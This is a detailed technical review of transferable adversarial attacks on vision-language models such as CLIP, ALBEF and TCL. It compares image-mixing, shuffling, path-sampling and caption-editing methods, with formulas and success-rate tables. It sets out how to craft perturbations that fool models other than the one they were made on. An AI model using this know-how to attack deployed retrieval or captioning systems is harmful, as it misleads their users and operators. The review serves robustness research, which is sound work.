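The method takes a random 40% of the Flickr30K test captions, about 2,000, and computes their embeddings on the surrogate. A singular value decomposition of these embeddings gives perpendicular directions that span them. The method uses these directions to build a matrix P, which removes the part of any embedding that lies outside the span. The new loss compares the image and caption embeddings after P has been applied to both.

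As printed, the projection should change almost nothing. Projecting both embeddings and taking their dot product gives the same number as projecting only the caption. A caption from the chosen 40% already lies in the span, so P leaves it unchanged. The effect on other captions should also be slight, because these models' embeddings have only a few hundred dimensions and 2,000 varied captions will normally span all of them, which makes P the identity matrix.

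The reported results do show an effect, but it doesn't depend on the captions. Adding the projection to DRA raised the success rate from ALBEF to TCL from 91.57% to between 94.4% and 95.2%, and from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT from 46.26% to between 47.1% and 49.1%. The rates were similar whether the projection used 10% of the captions or all of them. The gain on TCL is too consistent across the ten runs to be chance. It may come from something the formulas omit, such as keeping only the strongest directions, or from another difference in the loss. For instance, the printed loss is a plain dot product, which isn't divided by the embedding lengths as cosine similarity requires.

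### What SA-AET gained

The table gives the success rates Jia and colleagues report for text retrieval on Flickr30K at 8/255. All three attacks also alter the captions.

| Surrogate → target | SGA | DRA | SA-AET |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → TCL | 87.88 | 91.57 | 96.42 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 36.69 | 46.26 | 55.58 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 39.59 | 49.55 | 57.22 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 22.42 | 27.84 | 36.60 |
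| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 53.26 | 64.88 | 71.01 |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 15.64 | 19.50 | 23.98 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 39.02 | 48.47 | 54.11 |

SA-AET's lead over DRA is about as large as DRA's lead over SGA. When attacks were transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, SA-AET succeeded on 76 more images than DRA. If the gains simply add up, the projection accounts for at most 23 of these, and most of the improvement comes from sampling from part A. This is the best evidence in either paper that sampling from the clean side of the triangle helps.

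On MSCOCO, which has a larger test set, the success rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT was 63.72% for SGA, 69.25% for DRA and 76.57% for SA-AET. The MSCOCO table contains at least one copying error, because the row for Co-Attack with TCL as the surrogate repeats the Flickr30K row exactly. The rows for SGA, DRA and SA-AET show no such problem. The results also depend heavily on the setting. Ren and colleagues list SA-AET at only 37.81% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K, in a table whose other rows resemble results at 2/255.

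Jia and colleagues also use a measure that doesn't depend on rankings. For each pair of models, they divide the loss a transferred example causes on the target by the loss from an example made directly on the target. DRA scored only slightly higher than SGA on this ratio, which agrees with its small lead at R@10, and SA-AET scored much higher than both. DRA seems to push many images just past the point where the top-ranked caption changes, while SA-AET moves the target's embeddings much further apart.

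### Learning the weights

Both attacks draw their weights at random from a hand-chosen region. *DDGA* (2026) argues that a few random draws are an unstable way to find good blends, so it learns a distribution over the weights instead.

The weights are drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard choice for positive numbers that sum to 1. It has three positive parameters, a₁, a₂ and a₃, one for each corner of the triangle. The average weight on corner k is aₖ/a₀, where a₀ is the sum of the parameters. Parameters of (1, 1, 1) spread the blends evenly over the triangle. Parameters of (6, 3, 1) give average weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a soft version of part A, and the weight on the clean image has a standard deviation of about 0.15. Parameters of (60, 30, 10) give the same averages with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The attack can therefore adjust both where it samples and how widely.

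*DDGA* tunes the parameters by policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning. If R(w) is the score of a blend with weights w, and p(w; a) is the probability density of drawing those weights, then

∇ₐ E[R(w)] = E[ R(w) · ∇ₐ log p(w; a) ]

The attacker draws some blends, scores them, and shifts the parameters so that high-scoring blends become more likely. This requires only the scores, so the attacker doesn't have to differentiate through the random draw.

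Under the Dirichlet distribution, the weights on two different corners j and k have covariance −aⱼaₖ / (a₀²(a₀+1)), which is negative because more weight on one corner leaves less for the others. Random points in such a thin triangle can nearly coincide, and averaging near-identical gradients achieves little. *DDGA* therefore uses the covariance to construct perturbations at right angles to one another, so that the gradients differ more. According to *DDGA*, the method beats earlier transfer attacks on retrieval and captioning across several models.

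Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models by Closed-Form Alignment*, train models to withstand blends of a clean image and the intermediate images of an attack. Instead of drawing these blends at random, they derive a formula equivalent to sampling the region the blends cover evenly and infinitely often.

Too few samples were probably not the main problem for these attacks. DRA's success rate was flat between three and seven blends per step, and Jia and colleagues found the same for SA-AET, whose rate from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT stayed between 54.2% and 55.6%. The objective that the learned distribution maximises matters more. An attacker without access to the target can score blends only on the surrogate, and DRA's selection rule illustrates the risk. If the score is the surrogate's loss alone, the learned weights may drift towards the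 current image, away from the part of the triangle that transferred best. The final values of a₁, a₂ and a₃ would show whether this happens.

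## The case for mixing in other images or rearranged parts

The blends that path sampling uses all show the same scene in the same arrangement, and so do resized copies. Another family of attacks assumes that this is too little variety. A surrogate may recognise a scene partly in ways specific to that model, such as by relying on one region of the picture or on which pixels fall in the same patch. Those ways of recognising the scene still work on copies that leave it intact, so the gradient still depends on them.

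The proposed remedy is to compute the gradient on pictures that contain content from other images or whose parts are out of place. Some attacks blend in another photograph, some use enlarged pieces of the same photograph, and some change only its layout. The idea began with blending in other photographs, but for VLP models the evidence is better for the other two methods.

### Admix

The starting point was mixup, a way of training classifiers on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportion. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) first tried mixup unchanged in an attack on the classifier Inception-v3. It cut white-box success from 100% to 71.8% and barely raised transfer to Inception-v4, from 43.6% to 44.2%. They suggested that this was because mixup treats both images equally, so the second can overwhelm the first, and because blending the labels adds a gradient that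 belongs to the second image's category.

Admix keeps the second picture small and leaves the label alone:

x̃ = γ · (x + η · x′)

Here x is the current adversarial image, x′ is a random image from another category, η is 0.2, and γ takes the values 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. At each step the attacker draws three other images, forms all fifteen blends, and averages the gradients of the classifier's loss, always with the original label y:

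g(x) = (1/15) Σ ∇ₓ J( γ · (x + 0.2x′), y )

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 in the adversarial image and 200 in the other image. The sum is 120 + 0.2 × 200 = 160, and the five copies have the values 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10. The surrogate receives those five values, but the update starts from 120, as in path sampling. The other image has one sixth of the total weight in the sum (0.2 out of 1.2).

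With η = 0, Admix uses only the darkened copies and becomes the method of Lin and colleagues, so comparing the two shows what the foreign image adds. When adversarial images made on Inception-v3 were tested on ResNet-101, the success rate was 53.2% with random resizing, 62.7% with darkened copies alone and 75.2% with Admix. Admix also had the highest success rate on every other pair of classifiers.

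Those three methods average over one, five and fifteen copies per step, so the comparison favours Admix. When Zhao and colleagues gave each method the same number of copies, Admix fell well behind random resizing. Averaging probably explains part of Admix's original lead, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing Admix's blending with CutMix, which pastes in a patch of the other image, and kept the rest of the procedure the same. CutMix did much worse than Admix, and on adversarially trained classifiers it did worse than the darkened copies.

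They took this result as support for their explanation that Admix works because adding a small share of an image from another category moves the picture towards the classifier's decision boundary, where the gradient might point more accurately across it. Pasting a patch does not reliably have that effect. The inference is weak because CutMix also deletes part of the original picture, which could reduce transfer regardless of what happens at the boundary.

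### When a caption replaces the label

Admix relies on class labels in ways that do not carry over to VLP models. A classifier's categories let the attacker pick a second image that does not show the labelled object, but caption collections have no categories. If the caption is "a man rides a horse", a second photograph drawn at random from Flickr30K may well show another man, or a man riding a bicycle, and would then partly support the caption the attack is trying to break.

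Keeping the original caption for a mixed image is also riskier than keeping the label. The encoder has to represent both scenes in a single embedding, so the image matches the caption less well even before the attack changes anything. The gradient is still useful for breaking the original match if the second image makes up a small share of the blend, but with a large share it is computed for an image that the caption no longer fits.

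Rearranging an image raises a similar problem. A cut-up photograph of a dog may still fit the label "dog", but rearranging a picture can make its caption false if the caption describes one thing as standing on, beside or behind another. An attacker therefore has to decide how much the content or layout can change while the caption still fits, or change the caption too.

### ScMix

Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*, brought mixing to VLP models in an attack called ETU. Its product is a universal perturbation, a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any photograph. They used a bound of 12/255 and learned the pattern from a set of captioned photographs, which they varied with a transformation called ScMix:

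1. The attacker crops two random regions of a photograph and enlarges each to full size, giving x¹ and x².
2. Self-mix blends the two crops: x̂ = w·x¹ + (1 − w)·x².
3. Cross-mix blends in another photograph xⱼ from the same batch: x̃ = 0.8x̂ + 0.2xⱼ.

The weight w is random, never below one half, and averages about 0.64. A typical blend is therefore about 51% one crop, 29% the other crop and 20% the foreign photograph. For example, if w is 0.6 and a pixel has the values 100 and 150 in the two crops and 200 in the foreign photograph, self-mix gives 120 and cross-mix gives 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 200 = 136.

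The attacker adds the perturbation after the blending, so the blending doesn't weaken it. The loss then pushes the embedding of the perturbed blend away from the embeddings of the clean photograph and its caption, and from the average of the two crops' embeddings, weighted by w. That average leaves out the foreign photograph, just as Admix doesn't use the second image's label.

ETU also uses what Zhang and colleagues call local utility reinforcement, in which the attacker cuts random pieces out of the perturbation, enlarges them to full size and requires them to work on their own.

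The table gives success rates at R@1 when a perturbation learned on CLIP-ViT and Flickr30K is applied to MSCOCO photographs. All five versions use local reinforcement and differ only in how they vary the photographs.

| Variation of the photographs | CLIP with ResNet-50 | CLIP with ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.27 | 43.49 |
| SGA's resizing | 68.38 | 39.11 |
| Self-mix only | 73.85 | 42.20 |
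| Admix | 75.56 | 44.14 |
| ScMix | 78.55 | 45.14 |

ScMix scores seven points higher than no variation on the ResNet-50 target and less than two points higher on the ViT-B/32 target. Its lead over resizing is larger, at ten points on one target and six on the other, but only because resizing did worse than no variation. Self-mix alone raises the score on ResNet-50 and slightly lowers it on ViT-B/32. Adding a different photograph to self-mix raises the score on both, by 4.7 and 2.9 points.

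Both of these targets are versions of CLIP, and Zhang and colleagues found that mixing behaves differently elsewhere. When they applied ScMix to the whole perturbation, without local reinforcement, they reported better attacks on CLIP and worse ones on ALBEF and TCL. They judged the harm against the version with local reinforcement and no mixing, which changes two things at once. A cleaner test compares ScMix on the whole perturbation with the same attack without either ingredient:

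| Surrogate → target (MSCOCO, text retrieval) | Without ScMix | With ScMix |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-ViT → CLIP-CNN | 59.13 | 65.47 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 25.93 | 24.65 |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 27.28 | 27.14 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 → ALBEF | 14.44 | 17.35 |
| CLIP with ResNet-50 → TCL | 16.98 | 19.89 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 25.75 | 23.54 |
| ALBEF → TCL | 45.00 | 32.54 |

By this measure, ScMix improves transfer from CLIP-ViT to CLIP-CNN and makes little difference on ALBEF and TCL. The largest loss occurs with ALBEF as the surrogate, where ScMix lowers transfer to TCL by more than twelve points. With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP as the surrogate, it improves transfer to both fused models, ALBEF and TCL. The choice of surrogate thus seems to matter at least as much as the choice of target.

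Zhang and colleagues suggest that a universal perturbation already learns from a whole dataset, and that adding more inputs makes it overfit the surrogate. This explanation is odd, since more varied data normally reduces overfitting. Still, their remedy of using the blended photographs to train only the enlarged pieces of the perturbation does work. With the full ETU, attacks transferred from CLIP-ViT succeed 32.43% of the time on ALBEF, up from 29.21% with local reinforcement alone, and 34.02% of the time on TCL, up from 31.40%.

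### Enlarged pieces of the same photograph

*MAA* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2025), a later attack from the same group, uses no content from other images and returns to making a separate perturbation for each photograph. It starts from the fact that a Vision Transformer cuts an image into fixed square patches and processes each patch as a unit. A detail that straddles two patches is split between them, so a perturbation made on that model may depend on where the cuts fall.

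The attack enlarges the adversarial image by a random factor between 1.25 and 2 in each direction, then cuts out a series of windows that together cover it. The windows come in pairs, with the second shifted from the first by a few pixels, less than the width of a patch. With patches 16 pixels wide, columns 15 and 16 (counting from 0) belong to different patches. If the window moves five pixels to the right, those columns become 10 and 11 and share a patch. The attack compares the adversarial and clean images at many layers inside the encoder as well as at its output.

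With CLIP-ViT as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 4/255, MAA had a 54.36% success rate in text retrieval on Flickr30K against ViT-L/14, a larger CLIP model, compared with 42.54% for DRA and 32.14% for SGA. Against ALBEF, the rates were 31.80% for MAA, 30.28% for DRA and 14.86% for SGA.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced only the transformation in MAA. One replacement, SIA, cuts the image into blocks and applies a different random change to each.

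| Transformation inside MAA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | CLIP-CNN | ALBEF | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.47 | 38.83 | 12.62 | 13.91 |
| ScMix | 24.66 | 37.04 | 12.30 | 13.28 |
| Enlarging only | 26.50 | 38.60 | 12.41 | 14.75 |
| Sliding windows only | 42.58 | 62.32 | 22.94 | 30.03 |
| Random resizing and padding | 42.12 | 62.45 | 27.22 | 31.61 |
| SIA | 42.94 | 63.22 | 27.42 | 35.09 |
| Enlarging and sliding | 54.36 | 72.23 | 32.45 | 41.42 |

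Enlarging and sliding the image together beat random resizing by five to twelve points, one of the clearest direct wins over resizing. In the table, enlarging alone adds almost nothing, while sliding alone does about as well as random resizing on the CLIP targets. Random resizing also moves the image, because it pads the enlarged copy at a random position. Resizing therefore seems to help by moving the image relative to the patch grid, and enlarging seems to help only when combined with that movement.

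ScMix adds nothing in this table. On ViT-L/14, its rate of 24.66% is no better than the 24.79% that altered captions achieve without any image perturbation. ScMix may help ETU because a universal perturbation must work on unseen photographs, which makes other photographs useful training data. A perturbation made for one photograph only has to work on that photograph, so blending in others may mostly disturb the gradient. If so, ETU's success with ScMix is weak evidence that mixing helps ordinary attacks, which make a separate perturbation for each image.

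MAA's advantage depends heavily on the surrogate. With ALBEF as the surrogate and CLIP-ViT as the target, MAA succeeded on 39.14% of images and SGA on 38.65%, a difference of four images out of 815.

### Rearranging the layout

Shuffling moves parts of an image without changing their content. Engineers had already shuffled blocks of training images in adversarial training so that classifiers would rely less on global structure. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models*, Liu, Zhou and He (2025) tried this in SGA, calling a shuffle of the whole picture "global shuffle". Their own attack, LSSA, shuffles only one quadrant of the picture, which it cuts into four blocks and reorders. The rest of the picture stays in place, so most of the spatial relations in the caption remain true. Each step uses twenty copies shuffled this way.

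With ALBEF as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 2/255, white-box success in text retrieval was 97.24% for SGA, 96.45% for local shuffle and 91.97% for global shuffle. Local shuffle transferred best to TCL, with a success rate of 56.16%, compared with 48.26% for global shuffle and 44.68% for SGA. This fits the idea that an image no longer matches its caption if it is rearranged too much.

The gap between SGA and local shuffle overstates the value of shuffling, though. The local-shuffle row matches, digit for digit, a row for the full attack without its caption-stage sampling, which implies that it also benefits from momentum. A separate ablation on TCL adds the components one by one:

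| Version (ALBEF → TCL, text retrieval) | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| SGA | 44.68 |
| SGA without its third stage | 45.42 |
| … plus local shuffle | 52.79 |
| … plus local shuffle and sampling | 56.16 |
| … plus local shuffle, sampling and momentum (LSSA) | 59.43 |

Sampling here affects only the caption. The attacker chooses the altered word by how poorly it matches the clean image and twenty random neighbours of the finished adversarial image. DRA similarly uses three images at this stage. The shuffle alone adds 7.4 points, or 70 of 949 images.

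Liu and colleagues also removed the shuffled copies from the complete attack, which weakened it by 4.69 points on TCL, 1.33 on CLIP-ViT and 0.72 on CLIP-CNN. The two CLIP differences amount to about eleven and six images, which is within sampling error. Resizing also helped most on TCL.

The results change at the larger bound of 8/255, where LSSA reached 54.36% from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, against 37.30% for SGA, and 45.88% from CLIP-ViT to ALBEF, against 22.63% for SGA. The ablations use the smaller bound, so they do not show how much of these leads comes from the shuffle. Layout methods may look stronger at the larger bound because it gives the attack more room for changes that work across many layouts at once.

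Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, go further than LSSA by disturbing the whole image. Their attack, 2S-GDA, combines resizing at several scales with block shuffle and rotation (BSR), which cuts the image into blocks, reorders them and rotates each one. It also widens the choice of replacement words and omits SGA's third stage.

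The abstract reports that 2S-GDA improves transfer by up to 11.17 points. That figure comes from attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, where 2S-GDA reaches 74.85% and SGA-BSR reaches 63.68%. SGA-BSR is SGA with block shuffle and rotation added, so both attacks use the same image transformation and the gain comes mostly from the changes to the captions. The paper's ablations are consistent with this. They remove the two-stage order and each of the two word-selection modules, but never the image transformation.

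The value of the transformation appears one step earlier in the same table, between SGA and SGA-BSR:

| Surrogate → target (text retrieval, 8/255) | SGA | SGA-BSR | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 39.14 | 63.68 | 24.54 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 42.66 | 71.26 | 28.60 |
| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 22.73 | 49.64 | 26.91 |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 15.54 | 24.19 | 8.65 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 42.58 | 52.15 | 9.57 |

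When attacks are transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, block shuffle and rotation make them succeed on 200 more of the 815 images. This gain is more than twice DRA's gain over SGA and too large to be due to chance. The gains are much smaller when the surrogate is a convolutional network, which has no fixed patch grid. This agrees with the evidence from MAA that much of what these methods average out is tied to the grid.

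In the same paper, Chen and colleagues also added block shuffle and rotation to the two path-sampling attacks, SA-AET and DRA. Success from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT rose from 55.58% to 75.21% for SA-AET but fell slightly for DRA, from 47.12% to 46.75%. This is unexpected because DRA is closely related to SA-AET and to SGA, which gained 24.5 points from the same transformation. The most likely reason is a difference in how the code combines the transformation with each attack, so the DRA result is poor evidence that the benefits of shuffling and path sampling overlap.

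Bending the picture disturbs its layout more smoothly than cutting it. *GLEAM* (Liu, Ouyang and Cui, 2025) uses a grid of control points to deform small regions while keeping the overall scene recognisable, then enlarges the result by a random factor between 1.1 and 1.8. A third module uses the intermediate adversarial images to guide the choice of words. The paper reports retrieval success rates 10–30% higher than earlier attacks. That gain is for all three modules combined, including the one that changes the text, so it cannot be credited to the warping alone.

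The strength of the warp matters. In attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, GLEAM succeeded on 86.66% of images with a grid of 30 × 30 points, 79.65% with 10 × 10 and 85.32% with 40 × 40. Doubling the displacement from its best value lowered the rate to 81.25%. Like LSSA's comparison of global and local shuffles, these figures suggest that attacks transfer best when the picture changes a good deal but still matches its caption.

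### Tests against resizing itself

Most of these papers compare a complete new attack with SGA, or add a transformation to SGA's resizing. Either comparison can show that the new attack is better, but not whether mixing or shuffling works better than resizing in the same place.

| Transformation | What it changes | Direct test against resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Admix | Adds a small share of another image | Yes, on classifiers and inside ETU |
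| ScMix | Blends two crops with another photograph | Yes, inside ETU and inside MAA |
| MAA's sliding windows | Shows enlarged pieces of the same photograph | Yes |
| SADCA's crops | Shows enlarged, altered pieces and joins captions | Yes |
| LSSA's local shuffle | Reorders one corner | No, only added to SGA's resizing |
| Block shuffle and rotation | Reorders and rotates blocks | Yes, inside SADCA, but not in 2S-GDA |
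| GLEAM's warping | Bends small regions and rescales the whole | Compared with complete attacks |

The fullest test comes from *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026), which introduced the attack SADCA. SADCA crops random regions of the adversarial image, enlarges them and applies random image edits. It also joins pairs of captions of the same photograph into single texts. Joining captions addresses the same problem that mixup tried to solve by blending labels, with the advantage that both captions remain true of the picture.

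The SADCA experiments kept the rest of the attack fixed and replaced this whole module with random resizing, SIA or block shuffle and rotation:

| Surrogate → target (text retrieval) | Random resizing | SIA | Block shuffle and rotation | SADCA's module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF → CLIP-ViT | 73.37 | 70.55 | 77.30 | 81.10 |
| ALBEF → CLIP-CNN | 74.46 | 73.18 | 78.80 | 85.44 |
| TCL → CLIP-ViT | 75.71 | 71.66 | 79.97 | 78.28 |
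| CLIP-ViT → ALBEF | 49.95 | 77.69 | 79.35 | 87.07 |
| CLIP-ViT → TCL | 48.37 | 79.45 | 80.30 | 87.04 |
| CLIP-CNN → ALBEF | 23.77 | 42.46 | 37.02 | 49.43 |
| CLIP-CNN → CLIP-ViT | 56.69 | 76.56 | 69.20 | 77.18 |

The cleanest comparison is between random resizing and block shuffle and rotation, because SADCA's own module also changes the captions. When adversarial images made on ALBEF and TCL are tested on CLIP, shuffling gains only about four points over resizing, and SIA does worse than resizing. When the images are made on CLIP-ViT and tested on ALBEF and TCL, shuffling gains about thirty points, so resizing is a much weaker baseline with CLIP-ViT as the surrogate.

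The ETU and MAA results hint at the same split, since mixing or cropping helped most when CLIP was the surrogate and did little or caused harm when ALBEF was. One possible reason is that CLIP's developers used random square crops as their only augmentation, whereas ALBEF's developers also applied random distortions such as rotation and shearing. A surrogate that has already learned to ignore rearranged or distorted pictures would have less of the model-specific gradient that these transformations remove. Nobody has tested this, and the SGA-BSR results count against it, because ALBEF gained about as much from shuffling as CLIP-ViT did.

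SADCA's results also limit how much of an attack's success we can attribute to any transformation. In the SADCA paper, SGA succeeded on 36.69% of images when transferring from ALBEF to CLIP-ViT, and the full SADCA succeeded on 81.10%, a gain of 44 points. SADCA still reached 73.37% with plain random resizing in place of its own transformation module. About 37 of the 44 points therefore came from the other half of the attack, which changes the loss and the way images and captions guide each other.

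## The case that image diversity is not the bottleneck

Some researchers go further than the SADCA results and argue that attacks on VLP models have focused on the wrong problem, and that they fail to transfer because they are poorly directed. An attack may replace a word that matters little to the picture, push the image away from things it doesn't show, or follow a gradient that suits only the surrogate. Computing that gradient on more copies of the image, they argue, would help little.

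Ren and colleagues make this case most fully. They first tried more elaborate losses, borrowed from contrastive learning, that compare the current image-caption pair with other pairs, but these mainly raised white-box success and did little or nothing for transfer. Their attack, SimVLA, removes operations. At a bound of 2/255, it succeeds on 94.79% of images on its surrogate, ALBEF, slightly less than SGA's 96.98%. On CLIP-ViT, it reaches 52.52%, compared with 32.39% for SGA.

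### SimVLA's three changes

The first change concerns which word to replace. BERT-Attack chooses it from the caption alone, and SimVLA brings in the image:

1. The attacker makes four copies of the clean image and adds random noise of up to 32 steps out of 255 to each pixel.
2. The attacker averages the four image embeddings.
3. As in BERT-Attack, the attacker masks each word in turn with a placeholder, but then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the averaged image embedding and the masked caption's embedding.
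4. The attacker replaces the word whose absence leaves the caption furthest from the image. BERT proposes the substitutes, as before, and the attacker keeps the one that fits the averaged image embedding worst.

The selection rule is

w* = argmax KL( ¼ Σᵢ f_I(x + δᵢ) ‖ f_T(t with w masked) )

where δᵢ is the noise on copy i.

The second change shortens the altered caption before the image attack. Ren and colleagues give the example of a caption that describes a dog playing with a ball under its owner's guidance, when the owner is not in the picture. Pushing the image away from "owner" wastes part of a very small perturbation. The attacker therefore masks each word again, finds the one least related to the image and deletes it. The attacker uses the shortened caption only to guide the image attack.

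This step may have a side effect that Ren and colleagues do not discuss. The attacker has just inserted a substitute chosen because it fits the image badly, so the least related word, which this step deletes, may often be the substitute itself. The image attack would then push against what remains of the original caption. Still, pairs of surrogate models delete the same word in 35–56% of captions, compared with 9.37% for random choice.

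The third change deletes SGA's last stage, the second text attack, so SimVLA keeps the captions from the first stage.

For the image attack, SimVLA also uses an existing optimiser, which Ren and colleagues treat as an add-on. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for image classifiers. The method looks for adversarial images on a broad plateau of high loss, because a narrow peak on the surrogate may be in a different place on another model. It samples points around the current image, shifts each one towards lower loss, and computes the gradients there, so the attack has to raise the loss even at nearby points where it is low. Finding those points would normally take extra gradient computations, but the method estimates the shift from gradients it computed in earlier steps.

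### Why a third stage can hurt

Lu and colleagues included the third stage so that image and text would guide each other and the two changes would work together. It has that effect on the surrogate, ALBEF, where Ren and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between SGA's altered images and captions of −0.093 with the stage and −0.083 without it. But on CLIP-ViT, removing the stage raises the attack's success rate from 32.39% to 35.71% of images, a gain of 27 out of 815, and from 44.07% to 48.32% in image retrieval. On TCL, removing it gains only eight images out of 949 in text retrieval, which is within sampling error.

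Ren and colleagues conclude that the third stage overfits the surrogate. Chen and colleagues independently found that it does harm, with a larger effect in their setting, where they worked at 8/255 and added block shuffle and rotation to SGA. Restoring the third stage cut their attack's ALBEF-to-CLIP-ViT success rate from 74.72% to 64.91%, a loss of 80 images. They attribute this to "semantic drift", meaning that the second round of word changes undoes earlier progress. In their measurements, the third stage moved the examples closer to the originals, raising the average cosine similarity from 0.43 to 0.49.

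One mechanism would account for both findings. The third stage searches for a caption that mismatches an image already perturbed to fool the surrogate. Many captions meet that test, including some that still describe the clean photograph fairly well. If the image perturbation barely affects the target, the target still matches such a caption to the adversarial image. The first stage chooses words that mismatch the clean photograph, so its captions do not depend on the image perturbation transferring.

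Another result from Ren and colleagues fits this account. When they reversed SimVLA's two remaining stages, so that the attacker chose words against the adversarial image, success on CLIP-ViT fell from 52.52% to 41.60%. On TCL, where image perturbations transfer well, it fell by only about one percentage point.

### What each change adds

Ren and colleagues undo one change at a time in their ablation. The table gives text retrieval rates on Flickr30K with ALBEF as the surrogate and a bound of 2/255.

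| Version | CLIP-ViT | TCL |
|---|---|---|
| SGA | 32.39 | 45.84 |
| Full SimVLA | 52.52 | 63.65 |
| SimVLA with the usual first stage | 41.60 | 60.85 |
| SimVLA without deleting a word before the image attack | 51.49 | 63.54 |
| SimVLA with the third stage restored | 45.77 | 62.65 |
| SimVLA with plain PGD | 50.67 | 59.43 |

On CLIP-ViT, the losses from undoing each change add up to about 20.6 points, close to SimVLA's lead of 20.1 points over SGA. The first stage accounts for more than half of that total, and the deleted word for about one point. On TCL, the four losses add up to only eight points, which leaves more than half of SimVLA's lead of almost eighteen points unexplained.

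The table omits CLIP-CNN because its rates look unreliable. SGA's rates on that model fit a base of 783 originally correct images, as in other papers, but SimVLA's fit 815, which is the base for CLIP-ViT. The R@10 bases also differ, at 971 for SGA and 984 for SimVLA. If the scoring used CLIP-ViT's list of correct answers, it would have counted some images that CLIP-CNN got wrong before any attack, and SimVLA's rates on CLIP-CNN would be too high.

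The image matters when choosing the word, but how the attacker varies the image makes little difference. SimVLA reached 42.94% on CLIP-ViT when Ren and colleagues chose the word from the text alone, 50.80% when they used the averaged text and image embeddings, and 52.52% when they used the image alone. Varying the image by rescaling, rotation or cropping instead of random noise gave 49.20%, 51.17% and 49.33%, respectively. In image retrieval, all four ways of varying the image scored between 60.12% and 60.31%.

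This last result cannot show whether mixing or shuffling would improve the image attack, because it concerns the copies that help choose a word, and the attacker computes no gradients on those copies. The row for plain PGD is more relevant. The published loss for the image attack contains only the current image, so the PGD version may use no altered copies at all, though Ren and colleagues do not state whether it keeps the noisy copies. If it uses none, an attack without image diversity reaches 50.67% on CLIP-ViT, well above SGA with its five scales.

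### Subtracting what belongs to the surrogate

A second line of work studies the direction of the image gradient rather than the captions. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) built perturbations on CLIP-ViT from three starting images: the real photograph and two with almost no content, random noise and the average of all photographs in the dataset. They then added each perturbation to the real photograph and tested it.

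The perturbations built without content lost much more of their strength on ALBEF and TCL than those built on the photograph, but they held up better on CLIP-CNN. Yu and colleagues also found that CLIP-ViT's gradient was better aligned with those of ALBEF and TCL when they computed it on the real photograph. They infer that part of every attack gradient reflects the surrogate model rather than the picture, and they call this part surrogate-specific bias. They report that all three kinds of perturbation reached 100% on CLIP-ViT, but that may be only because they divided the rates by the result on CLIP-ViT.

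The name is a little misleading, because a bias that carries over to CLIP-CNN is shared by a family of models. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern for universal perturbations. Perturbations made on a CLIP Vision Transformer transferred better to a CLIP ResNet-50 than to ALBEF or TCL, and strong transfer in one direction did not guarantee strong transfer in the other.

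The attack that Yu and colleagues built on this diagnosis, DeBias-Attack, estimates the bias and removes most of it. Each step runs as follows:

1. The attacker updates a main perturbation on the real photograph.
2. The attacker updates a reference perturbation on the dataset's average image plus slight fresh noise. An extra loss term keeps its effect different from that of the main perturbation.
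3. The attacker adds each perturbation separately to the real photograph and computes the gradients m (main) and r (reference).
4. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the attacker removes nine tenths of the shared part:

   c = max(m · r, 0) / ‖r‖², d = m − 0.9·c·r

5. The attacker adds d to the gradient at the final adversarial image and takes a step in the direction of the sign of the sum.

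With two pixels, m = (3, 1) and r = (2, 2), c is 1 and d is (1.2, −0.8). The correction reverses the sign at the second pixel. Since the attack uses only signs, the correction changes the update only at pixels where it reverses the sign.

The strength of the correction, 0.9 here, can be varied. With ALBEF as the surrogate and a bound of 8/255, Yu and colleagues report these text retrieval rates:

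| Correction strength | CLIP-ViT | CLIP-CNN | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.93 | 59.26 | 93.26 |
| 0.5 | 61.10 | 64.62 | 92.25 |
| 0.7 | 63.93 | 67.05 | 91.21 |
| 0.9 | 70.06 | 70.88 | 91.89 |
| 1.0 | 63.93 | 66.92 | 89.46 |

The correction helps on both versions of CLIP and slightly hurts on TCL, as expected if it removes something that ALBEF shares with TCL. The largest gain on CLIP-ViT is 13 points, or 107 images, at a strength of 0.9. This peak is suspiciously sharp, because removing the last tenth of the shared part lowers the gain by six points. Yu and colleagues tuned the strength on the same images they used for their reported results, so the seven-point gain at both 0.7 and 1.0 is probably a safer estimate.

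Even without its correction, DeBias-Attack reaches 56.93% on CLIP-ViT, while Yu and colleagues list SA-AET at 55.84%. This supports the view that diversity is not the bottleneck, because the published DeBias-Attack algorithm computes each gradient on a single image, without resizing, mixing or path sampling. Part of its strength probably comes from the text, because the attacker picks a new substitute word after every image step. SimVLA removes this kind of repetition, but DeBias-Attack scores each substitute against both the clean photograph and the adversarial one.

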